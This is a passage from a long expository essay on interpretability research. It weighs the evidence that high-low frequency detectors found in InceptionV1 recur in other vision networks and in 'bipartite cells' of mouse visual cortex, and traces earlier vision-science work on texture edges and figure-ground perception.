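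Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and comparatively low in the earliest and latest ones. For comparison, the researchers trained probes to recognize snakes, which are among ImageNet's categories, and the accuracy of those probes rose through the last layer. The difference makes sense if ResNet-18 uses changes in frequency to compute later features, while snakes are among the things its output has to identify.

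Konz and colleagues considered the middle peak consistent with the location of the detectors in Inception networks, but the match is loose. Accuracy was highest in the third of ResNet-18's four stages, which ends about 70% of the way through the network, whereas Schubert and colleagues found their detectors at around 30%. The two results are compatible, since later layers can preserve or sharpen information that earlier ones computed, but the probes do not confirm the 29–33% figure.

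#### Removing training pictures

To find out which pictures the concept depends on, the researchers used TRAK, which estimates how much each training picture affected a prediction. They removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring pictures, retrained the networks and trained new probes. Even removing 10,000 pictures, about 8% of the training set, did not change the probes' accuracy. The researchers concluded that networks learn the concept from many pictures rather than from a few special ones.

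That is plausible for something as common as a change in texture, but the measurement was unlikely to show otherwise. With 20 validation pictures, accuracy can change only in steps of five percentage points. Probes on the same network scored exactly the same however many pictures the researchers removed, and they blamed the small validation set for this. They also found that most of the concept pictures had similar TRAK scores. If all the pictures matter about equally, removing some will have little effect.

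#### Telling the concept from plain boundaries

Konz and colleagues also trained the probes mentioned earlier to distinguish the concept pictures from pictures of boundaries and curves. The probes' accuracy was about 75–90%, depending on the layer, and was highest in the second stage.

This set also had only 20 validation pictures. If a probe gets 16 of them right, or 80%, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%. Guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so the probes probably do distinguish the two concepts. Their exact accuracy and the ranking of the layers are much less certain. Averaging over five networks helps little, because all five were tested on the same pictures.

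The researchers also trained sparse probes, which can use only a few of a layer's outputs, and these did considerably worse than probes that use all of them. If ResNet-18 had one neuron for the whole concept, a probe restricted to that neuron should have done about as well as a full probe. The result does not rule out dedicated detectors, because the concept pictures came from fifteen neurons with different orientations, and a detector for one orientation would miss most of the pictures.

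#### Why a probe cannot show that the network uses something

Because researchers choose a probe's weights, the probe can detect a concept that the network itself doesn't use. Suppose two neurons output 3 and 1 when the concept is present, and 2 and 2 when it is absent. If the next layer uses only their sum, it receives 4 either way, so the concept cannot affect later layers. A probe that subtracts the second output from the first gets 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

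The probes therefore show that ResNet-18 probably contains information about changes in frequency in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Their lower accuracy in the earliest layers suggests that this information is harder to extract there.

The researchers defined the concept by which pictures strongly activate certain InceptionV1 neurons, and the probes learned to predict which pictures those are. If the neurons also respond more strongly to some colour or kind of subject, a probe can use that as well.

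### Vision transformers and networks trained without labels

All the networks discussed so far are convolutional and were trained on labelled pictures. Many newer ones are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and repeatedly combine information from different patches. Some of these are self-supervised, meaning they learn from unlabelled pictures.

The closest search for the feature in such a network is by Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer. They then picked out the 100 features most useful for estimating the distance to each part of a scene, and recorded how the activity of these features changed when they altered the pictures in five ways, including blurring, filtering out coarse patterns and warping.

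The features formed three clusters, which were sensitive to perspective lines, shadows and blurring. The researchers described the blurring cluster as responding to "abrupt changes in spatial detail or texture" and cited Schubert and colleagues for this pattern, so they evidently had high-low frequency detectors in mind.

This is suggestive, especially because DINOv2 learned without labels. But a feature that responds to fine texture anywhere would also respond less to a blurred picture. Fel and colleagues do not report rotating a boundary between two frequencies, swapping its sides or tracing the weights that produce these features. The cluster shows that DINOv2 has features related to local changes in detail, but not that it has a family of detectors with a preferred direction.

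Fel and colleagues also compared the cluster with "bokeh" features (bokeh is the photographer's word for the look of an out-of-focus area) from an earlier study. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) describes bokeh features as low-frequency detectors, among the simplest of 10,000 features from a ResNet50. By that description, they resemble InceptionV1's LF-factor more than its high-low frequency detectors, because they respond to smoothness itself.

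In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead trained one sparse autoencoder on three networks at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match pictures with text) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. The autoencoder turns one network's activity into a list of active features and has to reconstruct all three networks' activity from that list, so it favours features that the networks share.

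For each feature, the researchers calculated how evenly its firing was divided among the *M* networks:

*H* = −(1 / log *M*) × Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's firing that comes from network *i*. With three networks, *H* is 1 if the firing is split equally among them, about 0.63 if it is split equally between two, and 0 if the feature fires in only one. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features had an *H* of 1, and a second group clustered around 0.6. But a feature can fire equally often in two networks on different pictures, so the researchers also measured how often it fired in all three on the same patch. For the 100 or so most important features, this happened 50–80% of the time.

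The shared features included curves and a contrast between foreground and background, such as birds against the sky. The features that fired only for DINOv2 included several depth cues, such as lines converging in the distance. Thasarathan and colleagues do not mention high-low frequency detectors, but they studied only the final layer of each network. In convolutional networks these detectors appear about a third of the way through, so the omission is little evidence that transformers lack them.

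### How researchers now measure universality

Researchers have largely replaced comparison by eye with numerical measures. None of the studies below mentions high-low frequency detectors by name, but they show how researchers could better test the feature.

To match single neurons across two networks, researchers usually give both networks the same pictures and correlate the neurons' activity. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) found matching units this way in eight models, including self-supervised transformers and image generators. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) count two neurons as a match if each is the other's most correlated partner. They compared vision transformers of up to 5 billion parameters with image generators. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a network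 with ten times as many neurons had only about three to five times as many matches.

Untrained networks produced very few matches, so the method is unlikely to be creating them by chance. Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that the most useful features have their own neurons, while the rest are mixed together differently in each network. If so, a transformer could contain the information in a high-low frequency detector without any one neuron matching it. Olah and colleagues distrusted correlation, the measure used here, because of cases like the fur and dog detectors. Correlation would work best for finding candidates that researchers could then test with artificial patterns.

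Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, report a result that at first seems to count against universal low-level features. For each of 162 vision models, they calculated the similarities between its representations of 22,248 photographs of objects and reduced these similarities to 50 dimensions. They scored each dimension from 0 to 1 by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. The highest score was 0.54, whereas separate runs of the analysis on the same model typically agreed at 0.84.

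People who looked at the pictures behind each dimension usually found that the most universal dimensions grouped kinds of object, such as animals or food. Dimensions based only on appearance, such as colour or texture, were no more common among the universal dimensions than among the rest. However, these results come from the next-to-last layer. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths and found less grouping by kind of object. Their dimensions also sort whole photographs, and almost any photograph contains a place where fine texture meets smooth. A detector for such places could therefore be present in all 162 models without producing a dimension of its own.

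Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, found that classifiers discard much of the low-level information in their final layers, which is a further reason not to look for low-level features near the output. DINOv2 keeps this information. To compare two layers, they took each picture's nearest neighbour in one layer and checked how near it was in the other. Layers at similar relative depths usually matched best, which fits the narrow range of depths that Schubert and colleagues reported. The exception was iGPT, a transformer that predicts a picture pixel by pixel, whose layers all resembled the early layers of other networks.

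Comparisons of whole layers have become contentious because of the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the width and depth of networks distort common similarity scores. After correction for these effects, networks still agreed on which pictures were close neighbours, but most of the evidence for a shared overall arrangement disappeared. Agreement about neighbours also depends on how strict the test is. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), scores for vision models fell to around 5% when two networks also had to give each pair of pictures nearly the same similarity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that studies using different criteria have reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

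Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by searching for one known feature. They could run the rotating two-frequency patterns through DINOv2 and count the neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in its early layers that respond in only one direction and stop responding when both sides are equally fine. The same test on an untrained copy would show how many to expect by chance.

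## Recordings from mouse visual cortex

In 2020, Olah and colleagues raised the possibility that features shared by very different image classifiers also exist in animals' brains. They wrote that finding a feature in biology after researchers had predicted it from artificial networks would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality, and that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

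Ding, Tran and colleagues published the closest thing to a test in *Nature Neuroscience* in February 2026, after a first preprint in March 2023. Their paper, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, describes what they call bipartite cells, neurons in mice whose receptive fields have two parts. One part responds to a texture, usually a fairly fine one, even when the texture shifts. The other part responds to a specific, usually coarser pattern in a specific place.

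### Recording, predicting and playing back

The cells are in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes. Textbooks describe two main types of V1 cell. A simple cell responds to an edge or stripes at one angle and in one position, while a complex cell also has a preferred angle but tolerates shifts in position. Neuroscientists discovered these types by showing animals bars and gratings (patterns of evenly spaced stripes). With that approach, researchers can find only the kinds of tolerance they think to test.

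To rely less on such guesses, Ding and colleagues used an "inception loop", which alternates between recording from an animal and experimenting on a model of the recorded neurons. The name is unrelated to InceptionV1.

On the first day, the researchers showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second. The mice carried a gene that makes active neurons fluoresce, so a two-photon microscope, which scans living tissue with a laser, could record thousands of neurons at once.

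Overnight, the researchers trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any picture. The network had three convolutional layers shared across all the neurons and a separate output for each neuron. It also accounted for eye movements, pupil size and running speed, because these affect activity in a mouse's visual cortex.

To test the model, they used 100 photographs that they had left out of its training and had shown to the mouse ten times each. A neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model would make errors. The researchers therefore divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest correlation that this noise allowed:

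normalized correlation = measured correlation / highest possible correlation

For example, dividing a measured correlation of 0.50 by a ceiling of 0.70 gives 0.71, which was the median across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice. The square of 0.71 is about 0.5, so for a typical neuron the model explained about half of the variation that any model could have explained. This is good by the standards of the field, but the model could still be wrong about the images that matter most. So on the second day, the researchers used the model to design images, showed them to the mice, and recorded from the same neurons.

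### Twenty different images for each neuron

For each neuron, the researchers first optimized an image to produce the highest predicted response, much as Olah's group did for InceptionV1. I will call this the best image.

 They then made twenty copies of it, added different random noise to each, and adjusted all twenty together to make this quantity as small as possible:

*L* = (1/20) × Σ max(0.85 − *r*ᵢ / *r*₀, 0) − λ × min *d*(*I*ᵢ, *I*ⱼ)

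Here *r*ᵢ is the predicted response to image *I*ᵢ, and *r*₀ is the predicted response to the best image. The first term falls to zero once every image reaches 85% of the best image's response. In the second term, *d* is the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images, and the minimum picks out the most similar pair. The optimization therefore keeps increasing the difference between the two most similar images, which prevents it from producing a few groups of near-duplicates. The weight λ sets how much variety counts.

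The researchers called the results "varied exciting inputs". They adapted the method from the 2018 work on diverse feature visualizations of artificial networks. Santiago Cadena and Alexander Ecker worked on both studies.

This measure of variety has an advantage over the one used on neuron 136 in InceptionV1, which compared textures but not their positions. Swapping the two sides of an image changes most of its pixels, so the mouse method gives a higher score to a set of images that includes such a swap, if the neuron still responds. A cell that responded to either polarity would probably have produced images of both polarities.

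The researchers first tried the method on simulated cells. As expected, it gave nearly identical images for simple cells, and stripes at one angle but in different positions for complex cells. Some of the real neurons resembled simple cells, and a few resembled complex cells. For others, the images looked like pieces cut from a single sheet of texture. For many neurons, however, only one part of the image varied in this way, while the rest stayed the same.

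The boundaries between simple, bipartite and complex cells are not sharp. Ding and colleagues calculated an index of how well a neuron's predicted response is maintained as texture fills more of its receptive field. The median was 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for mouse neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. "Bipartite" therefore describes a broad middle range of neurons. The article gives no count of bipartite cells comparable to the fifteen detectors in mixed3a.

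### What the neurons did in living mice

To test the two-part description, the researchers built new images from it:

image = *m*ᵥ × *T* + *m*ꜰ × best image

*T* is a randomly chosen piece of an optimized texture. The masks *m*ᵥ and *m*ꜰ select the texture part and the fixed part of the receptive field. For comparison, the researchers also made images in which texture filled the whole field. They showed all of these to the mice, along with several controls:

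| Image shown to the mouse | Average response | Relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Varied images | 75% | Best image |
| Texture in one part, fixed pattern in the other | 86% | Varied images |
| Texture over the whole field | 31% | Varied images |
| Best image with random alterations | 55% | Varied images |
| Natural patches similar to the best image | 63% | Varied images |
| Best image without its fixed part | 74% | Best image |
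| Best image without its texture part | 33% | Best image |

The model had predicted 85% for the varied images, and the real neurons responded somewhat less than that, though still strongly. Both the random alterations and the natural patches were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images were, yet they drove the neurons less. The neurons therefore tolerate specific changes, and similarity to the best image is not enough to produce a strong response.

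The best evidence for two parts is the gap between 86% for the two-part images and 31% for texture over the whole field. If these neurons tolerated shifts everywhere, both kinds of image should have worked about equally well. The last two rows of the table show that both parts contribute, the texture part more. Those figures may understate how much each part matters, because the masks had blurred edges and some of the removed content remained visible.

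Mice have poor eyesight, so the researchers tested whether the varied images all looked the same to them. A simple classifier trained on the activity of the whole recorded population told pairs of these images apart with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Information about which image the mouse was looking at therefore reached V1, even though a single neuron responded strongly to both.

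In nine of the 14 mice, the researchers chose neurons with relatively high tolerance for variation. In the other five, they chose at random from the roughly 79% of recorded neurons whose responses were reliable and well predicted, and found similar results. The two-part description therefore applies beyond neurons chosen for high tolerance, but less is known about the fifth of neurons that the model predicted poorly.

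### Frequency and boundaries in the model

Ding and colleagues used the model to test whether the two parts differ in spatial frequency and whether the neurons respond to the boundaries of objects. These tests used 1,200 neurons from six mice. The test pictures were not played back to the animals, so the playback results in the table do not show that either idea is true.

In the two-part images, the texture part had a higher median frequency than the fixed part for about 77% of neurons and a lower one for about 5%. The researchers then put 10,000 patches of natural photographs into one part of each neuron's field while keeping the other part unchanged. In 79% of neurons, the predicted response tended to fall as the frequency in the fixed part rose. In 65%, it tended to rise with the frequency in the texture part.

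These tendencies were common but weak. The median correlations were −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the texture part, so frequency explained about 2% of the variation for the fixed part of a typical neuron and less than 1% for the texture part. The content of a patch evidently affects these neurons far more than its median frequency does.

#### Birds and gratings

To study boundaries, the researchers used 11,788 photographs of birds in which people had outlined each bird. They cut the photographs into more than a million patches and, for each neuron, found the 100 that the model predicted would activate it most. These patches were more likely than random ones to contain the edge of a bird. For 51% of neurons, they also lined up better than random patches with the division between the two parts, with the bird in the texture part and the background in the fixed part. For 5% of neurons,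 they lined up worse.

Birds differ from their backgrounds in many ways, so the researchers next replaced both with gratings, keeping the outlines. Some pictures had a single grating throughout. In others, the bird's grating differed from the background's in frequency, angle or both. All the gratings had the same average brightness and contrast.

For 99.1% of neurons, the picture with the highest predicted response contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells instead responded most to a single grating. The texture part lined up with whichever side had the finer grating, whether that was the bird or the background.

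The 99.1% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because three of the four kinds of picture had boundaries, so a neuron unaffected by boundaries would still have had one in its top picture about 75% of the time. The percentages also show only which kind of picture drew the strongest response, not how much stronger that response was. A neuron counted under "frequency alone" might respond almost as strongly to a difference in angle.

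Brightness also complicates these results, as it did for the artificial patterns used on InceptionV1. The coarsest gratings repeated every 58° of the mouse's field of view, so a single dark or bright stripe could fill a neuron's entire fixed part. The fixed part could therefore sometimes be responding to little more than a bright or dark patch.

### Ruling out other explanations

A two-part receptive field could be an artefact of two-photon imaging, which can mix the signals of neighbouring cells. A simple cell mixed with a texture cell might look like a single cell with a two-part field. The researchers therefore recorded from six mice with Neuropixels probes, fine electrodes that pick up electrical spikes. Models of these neurons gave similar values for tolerance and two-part structure. Neurons whose recordings showed more signs of mixing did not score differently.

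Eye movements could also make a neuron seem tolerant of shifts when it is not, because a pattern that shifts on the screen may not have shifted on the retina. Models trained only on trials with small eye movements gave similar results to models trained on trials with large ones. The two parts also did not correspond to the centre and surround of a classical receptive field, in which stimuli in the surround change a neuron's response to stimuli in the centre.

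The researchers also tested two alternative descriptions of the receptive field. In one, both parts tolerated shifts in their own texture. In the other, the field was undivided, and a fixed pattern and a shifting texture overlapped across all of it. The images produced from both descriptions resembled the varied images less and drove responses less effectively.

Finally, the researchers started the optimization from pure noise, retrained the model from different random weights, used another network design and measured variety in another way. The images for a given neuron remained similar. An earlier version of the article, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), adds that images made with a different measure of variety worked about as well in living mice. Together with the playback results, this is strong evidence that the neurons themselves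 have the two-part structure. The frequency results lack support from playback, so they depend more on the model being right.

### How close the match is

Ding and colleagues compared bipartite cells with high-low frequency detectors in their discussion section. They wrote that the differences between the two parts closely parallel what Schubert's group had found, and that such a feature may be common to biological and artificial vision. They did not measure the similarity. Their article reports no analysis of InceptionV1's neurons, and they did not show the mice the rotating two-frequency patterns that Schubert's group had used.

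Ding and colleagues made a stronger claim in the 2025 preprint, suggesting in its abstract that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The abstract of the published article does not mention artificial networks' features.

The two kinds of neuron compare as follows:

| | High-low frequency detectors | Bipartite cells |
|---|---|---|
| Fine side | Fine texture in general | A preferred texture, even if it shifts |
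| Coarse side | Coarse patterns in general | A particular pattern in a fixed place |
| Finer detail on one side | All fifteen neurons | About 77% of neurons, in the model |
| Preferred angles | Cover the full circle | Not reported |
| Inputs | Two groups of earlier neurons | Unknown |
| Main use | Boundary detection | Boundary detection suggested, not traced |

The match is better on the high-frequency side. When the researchers replaced a neuron's preferred texture with one optimized for another neuron, the response fell only to 74%. These neurons are therefore more selective than InceptionV1's HF-factor, but they still respond fairly well to other textures.

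On the coarse side, the LF-factor in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* largely ignores angle, whereas a mouse neuron's fixed part responds to one pattern. Replacing that pattern with random natural patches reduced the response to 55%. Some of those patches must have contained fine detail, which would also lower the response of a high-low frequency detector, so the drop alone does not establish this difference. But the weak correlation between frequency and predicted response suggests that low frequency is not enough for the mouse neurons.

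A high-low frequency detector has two general inputs, so it should tolerate shifts on both sides. Ding and colleagues rejected a description of this kind, with two shifting textures, which fitted the mouse neurons worse than the description with one fixed part. On this evidence, a typical bipartite cell is not simply a biological copy of a high-low frequency detector.

Researchers could easily check this by applying the mouse method to InceptionV1. They would make twenty images for neuron 136, varied as measured pixel by pixel, and see whether the smooth side changed from one image to the next. If it stayed fixed, the resemblance would be closer than the weights suggest. They could also show mice a fine texture next to many different coarse patterns of equal frequency and brightness. A neuron like those in InceptionV1 would respond to most of them.

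#### How the brain builds the cells

The comparison also has no equivalent of InceptionV1's weights. Ding and colleagues did examine connections between neurons, using the MICrONS dataset. It combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with an electron-microscope reconstruction of its wiring. They applied their method to a model of that mouse and analysed 19 neurons with 706 connections to others.

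On average, the neuron receiving a connection tolerated more variation than the neuron sending it. On an index where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1, the increase was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs that passed close to each other without connecting. The difference between these increases is statistically significant but small, and the sample included only 19 sending neurons.

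This result concerns tolerance in general and does not show which neurons supply the texture part of a bipartite cell and which supply the fixed part. Researchers therefore cannot yet tell whether the brain has counterparts of the HF-factor and the LF-factor, though they expect to learn more as others finish checking the reconstructed wiring. Olah and colleagues wanted a test of whether both features and connections match. Without the checked wiring, the mouse study can address only the features.

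### Whether a prediction came true

Nobody has shown that the mechanism in mice is the same as the one in InceptionV1, but some people have treated the mouse result as a clear success for interpretability. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a mechanism interpretability researchers had found in AI systems was "recently rediscovered in the brains of mice", which implies that the mechanism is the same. He was probably referring to the preprint on bipartite cells, since the description fits it.

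The suggestion can reasonably be called a prediction. Olah and colleagues named the feature and published the suggestion three years before the first preprint. The mouse researchers did not need to look for the feature, because they optimized images for each neuron without specifying what should appear in them. The mice had not learned to classify photographs, so if their neurons and InceptionV1's share a feature, the most likely reason is that both have to deal with scenes made of separate objects.

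The mouse result also suggests that frequency is useful even without camera focus, which was part of Olah and colleagues' explanation. Mice do not grow up looking at photographs, and the gratings that counted as fine in this experiment repeated every 6° to 16°. A thumb at arm's length covers about 2°, so ordinary optical blur would probably leave these broad stripes visible. For a mouse, frequency differences at this scale more likely come from the surfaces themselves than from blur.

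But the 2020 suggestion did not specify an animal, a brain area or how a neuron would have to respond to count as a match, so it is hard to say what result would have refuted it. It also came from neuroscientists who already thought such cells plausible, and physiologists had by then studied neurons that respond to edges defined by texture. The new finding in the mouse neurons was the combination of a shifting texture with a fixed pattern, which nothing in InceptionV1 had led anyone to predict.

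Olah and colleagues thanked the neuroscientist Sophia Sanborn, who is also one of the mouse study's 31 authors, for discussing possible links between their work and neuroscience. This connection could hardly have affected how the neurons responded to the images, but it may have made the mouse study's authors more likely to notice the resemblance. That is another reason to measure the resemblance directly.

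The prediction was therefore partly confirmed. According to a good model, many neurons in mouse V1 respond most when one side of their receptive field has finer detail than the other. This is moderate evidence that frequency differences are useful to very different visual systems. It is weaker than the "extremely strong evidence" Olah and colleagues had in mind, which would require the same feature to appear in both systems.

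News coverage can blur the difference between the two networks involved. In *How mice see* (2026), the Bernstein Network's press release about the study, Ecker says that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". He means the network trained on recordings from mice. InceptionV1 played no part in finding the cells, and the press release does not mention high-low frequency detectors.

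### Replication, behaviour and primates

No other laboratory appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism of the result. The most useful replication would show the frequency gratings to mice, because that part of the evidence relies most on the model.

It is also unclear whether mice use these neurons to see objects. Ding and colleagues cite experiments in which mice separated a figure from its background by texture, but those experiments emphasized differences in the angle or position of stripes. Training mice to find a figure that differs from its background only in frequency would show whether they can use that cue. Silencing bipartite cells during the task would show whether the cells matter for it, but they are mixed in with other neurons and would be hard to target.

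There are no published results on bipartite cells in monkeys or people. Ding and colleagues left primates to future work and noted that primate V1 is organized differently from mouse V1, despite some similarities. Researchers have already built predictive models of macaque V1 neurons, so they could make varied images for those neurons in the same way. Monkeys can also hold their gaze still, which would remove much of the uncertainty about eye movements, and they see much finer detail than mice. If monkey neurons responded to fine texture beside any coarse pattern, they would resemble InceptionV1's detectors more closely than the mouse neurons do.

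## Was the feature really unpredicted? Earlier theory in vision science and engineering

Neuroscientists had told Olah's group that animals might have high-low frequency detectors, so the feature may have surprised other researchers less than it surprised the group. "Unpredicted" could mean that the group did not expect the feature in an image classifier, that nobody had described it as a learned neuron, or that nobody had thought a visual system might compute it.

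There is little reason to doubt the authors' claim that they did not expect the feature. The 17 references in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* include four studies of animals' visual cortex but none on how people or machines find the boundary between two textures. If research on texture boundaries had led the authors to expect the feature, they would probably have cited it.

After finding similar neurons in several networks, Schubert and colleagues wondered at the end of their article whether the feature's existence "isn't so unnatural after all". They noted that photographers have a word for background blur, bokeh, and that blur in virtual reality can convey depth or, if handled badly, make users feel sick. By then, vision scientists and engineers had worked on closely related ideas for decades.

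### Edges without a change in brightness

Vision scientists call a difference in brightness a first-order edge and a difference in texture or contrast a second-order edge. Landy and Graham (2002), in *Visual Perception of Texture*, introduce second-order edges with the example of a photograph of a herd of zebras. The border between two animals need not involve any difference in colour or average brightness. Black meets white along some stretches, white meets black along others, and black meets black elsewhere, yet people still see a continuous outline.

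The usual explanation of how people see second-order edges is the filter-rectify-filter model. Suppose brightness is measured from mid-grey, and a row of pixels alternates between 1 and −1 on the left and stays at 0 on the right. Both sides average 0. A small first filter takes each pixel's value and subtracts the value of the pixel to its right. Away from the border, its outputs alternate between 2 and −2 on the left and are 0 on the right.

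The averages are still equal, so a larger filter that compared them would find nothing. The model therefore rectifies the outputs, for example by dropping their minus signs. Now every output on the left is 2 and every output on the right is 0. A second filter that subtracts the right-hand average from the left-hand one gives 2, which signals the edge. As a formula:

*R*(*x*) = Σ *G*(*u*) × |Σ *F*(*v*) × *I*(*x* + *u* + *v*)|

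Here *I* is the brightness at each point, *F* is the small filter, *G* is the large one, and the vertical bars take the absolute value. Without the bars, the two filters would combine into a single filter, as convolutional layers would without ReLU. ReLU would also work in place of the bars. The outputs on the left would then alternate between 2 and 0, averaging 1, which is still higher than the 0 on the right. Landy and Graham list this kind of rectification among the model's standard options.

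By 1991 the model was so common that Charles Chubb and Landy nicknamed it the "back pocket model", because researchers pulled it out to explain each new finding about texture. *Task-dependent contribution to edge-based versus region-based texture perception* (2024) still describes it as the widely held account. *Complex (second-order, Non-Fourier) channels*, a web page from Columbia University, credits John Robson with suggesting as early as 1980 that complex cells might separate textures.

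#### Versions based on spatial frequency

Landy and Graham review three early proposals about spatial frequency. In 1983 Hans Knutsson and Gösta Granlund suggested separating natural textures by how much of their variation falls in each frequency band. They tried this on patchworks of texture photographs.

In 1985 Hans-Christoph Nothdurft compared finding a texture edge to finding a brightness edge. One finds a brightness edge by looking for a steep change in brightness, and could find a texture edge by looking for a steep change in some other local property, such as orientation or scale. A high-low frequency detector responds to something very close to a steep change in local scale.

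The third proposal addressed the well-known finding that people immediately notice a patch of Xs in a field of Ls but have to search for a patch of Ts. Some researchers thought the visual system counted features such as line crossings. In 1988 James Bergen and Edward Adelson showed that simple filters with no preferred orientation could explain the difference. When they enlarged the Xs so that their dominant frequency matched that of the Ls, the patch became hard to see. Such filters resemble InceptionV1's HF-factor and LF-factor.

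Frequency also helps people when there is no border to find. In *Luminance spatial frequency differences facilitate the segmentation of superimposed textures*, Kingdom and Keeble (2000) found that textures laid on top of each other were easier to separate when they differed in frequency.

### Looking for the cells in cats and monkeys

Physiologists were looking for neurons that respond to second-order edges long before InceptionV1 existed. Zhou and Baker (1993), in *A Processing Stream in Mammalian Visual-Cortex Neurons for Non-Fourier Responses*, recorded from areas 17 and 18 of the cat's visual cortex and found cells that responded to patterns in ways that variations in brightness could not explain. These cells also responded to brightness in the ordinary way, with consistent preferences for orientation and direction of motion. Later recordings from area 18, including those in Mareschal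 and Baker's *A cortical locus for the processing of contrast-defined contours* (1998), supported the finding.

The evidence from monkeys is weaker. El-Shamayleh and Movshon (2011), in *Neuronal Responses to Texture-Defined Form in Macaque Visual Area V2*, tested 128 neurons in V2, the area after V1, with a herringbone pattern. It was made of broad bands filled with fine stripes, and the angle of the stripes alternated from one band to the next. The stripes always lay at 45° to the bands, so the researchers could tell whether a neuron's response depended on the angle of the stripes or of the bands.

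Most neurons followed the stripes, and only a handful followed the bands. In some others, the bands changed how strongly the neuron responded to the stripes. Smaller samples from monkey V1 and cat area 18 gave similar results, which makes the earlier cat findings look less typical of that area. El-Shamayleh and Movshon suggested that signals for texture edges become clearer in areas beyond V2, and brain-imaging studies of people had also indicated this.

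Others have interpreted the early areas differently. Hallum and Movshon (2014) proposed that primate cells signal both first-order and second-order edges. *Orientation-Cue Invariant Population Responses to Contrast-Modulated and Phase-Reversed Contour Stimuli* points out that most second-order patterns contain small local changes in brightness, and reports that a simpler model could explain the responses of neuron populations in macaque V1 and V2.

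These experiments mostly varied contrast or orientation, so they do not show that anyone had found a biological high-low frequency detector. In 2026, Ding and colleagues could still describe the combination in their bipartite cells as new. But the dispute is about where in the brain the computation happens, and researchers on all sides already knew what a neuron that detects texture edges would have to do.

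### Which side looks like the object

The filter-rectify-filter model explains how to find a texture edge, but not which side is the object. Psychologists call the object side the figure and the other side the ground. The idea that finer texture suggests a side is the figure also dates from the 1980s.

*The Interaction of Sensory & Perceptual Variables* (Weisstein, 1988), a final report to the US Air Force, lists predictions made for a project that began in 1984. One was that regions with high spatial frequencies would look like figure and regions with low frequencies like ground. This prediction came from Weisstein's view that the visual system analyses the figure slowly and in detail and the ground quickly and coarsely, and had nothing to do with camera focus.

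Victor Klymenko and Weisstein tested the prediction in 1986 with ambiguous pictures, such as the one that looks like either a vase or two faces. They filled the competing regions with stripes of different frequencies, from 0.5 to 8 cycles per degree of the visual field. People mostly saw the region with finer stripes as the figure, and the effect grew with the ratio between the two frequencies. Because the effect depended on relative frequency, the same stripes could look like figure beside a coarser pattern and ground beside a finer one.

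One of the pictures was a field divided into two parts. Schubert's group drew very similar artificial images 35 years later, also varying the frequency ratio.

Klymenko, Weisstein and colleagues (1989), in *Spatial and temporal frequency in figure-ground organization*, replotted the 1986 results for a circle divided into eight wedges and found that the results for all 20 frequency combinations went in the predicted direction. In a new experiment with 24 people, they kept average brightness equal and had each person match the contrasts by eye. The wedges with the finer pattern again looked like the figure for most of the viewing time, whether the picture was still or flickering.

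The cue is reliable on average but fairly weak. People's perception kept switching, so they sometimes saw the finer region as background. Flicker makes a region look like background, and when Klymenko and colleagues made the finer region flicker faster, neither cue consistently determined which region people saw as background.

Weisstein reports that people saw the finer stripes as nearer, and that an experiment with James Brown measured the effect by cancelling it with stereoscopic depth. If people had relied on texture as a depth cue, they would have seen the finer stripes as farther away, because texture gets finer with distance. On a surface covered in identical pebbles, for example, the distant ones look smaller and closer together.

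#### Blur and the border

Blur could explain why finer detail looks nearer, since backgrounds are often out of focus. By 1985 Alex Pentland had shown that blurring a partly hidden object makes the object in front seem to stand out more.

When one side of a border is sharp and the other is blurred, either side could be in front, because the camera may be focused on the foreground or the background. If someone photographs a distant hedge past a nearby fence post, the hedge is sharp and the post is blurred. The sharpness of the border resolves the ambiguity, because the border belongs to the nearer object and is about as sharp as that object. A sharp border suggests that the blurred side is the background, while a blurred border suggests that it is the foreground.

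A high-low frequency detector compares the two sides of a border. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does not report varying the sharpness of the border itself, so nobody has shown that the neurons can distinguish a sharp border from a blurred one. The neurons could supply the cue Weisstein studied, but the next layer of InceptionV1 apparently makes little use of it, since its boundary detectors mostly ignore which side has the higher frequency.

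### Comparing the two halves of a disc

Engineers used the same kind of comparison to find boundaries in photographs. In *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries*, Martin, Fowlkes and Malik (2004) distinguished the boundaries of objects from edges, which are sudden changes in a property such as brightness. Schubert's group later made a similar distinction. Ordinary edge detectors fired throughout textured areas and missed boundaries between textures of similar brightness.

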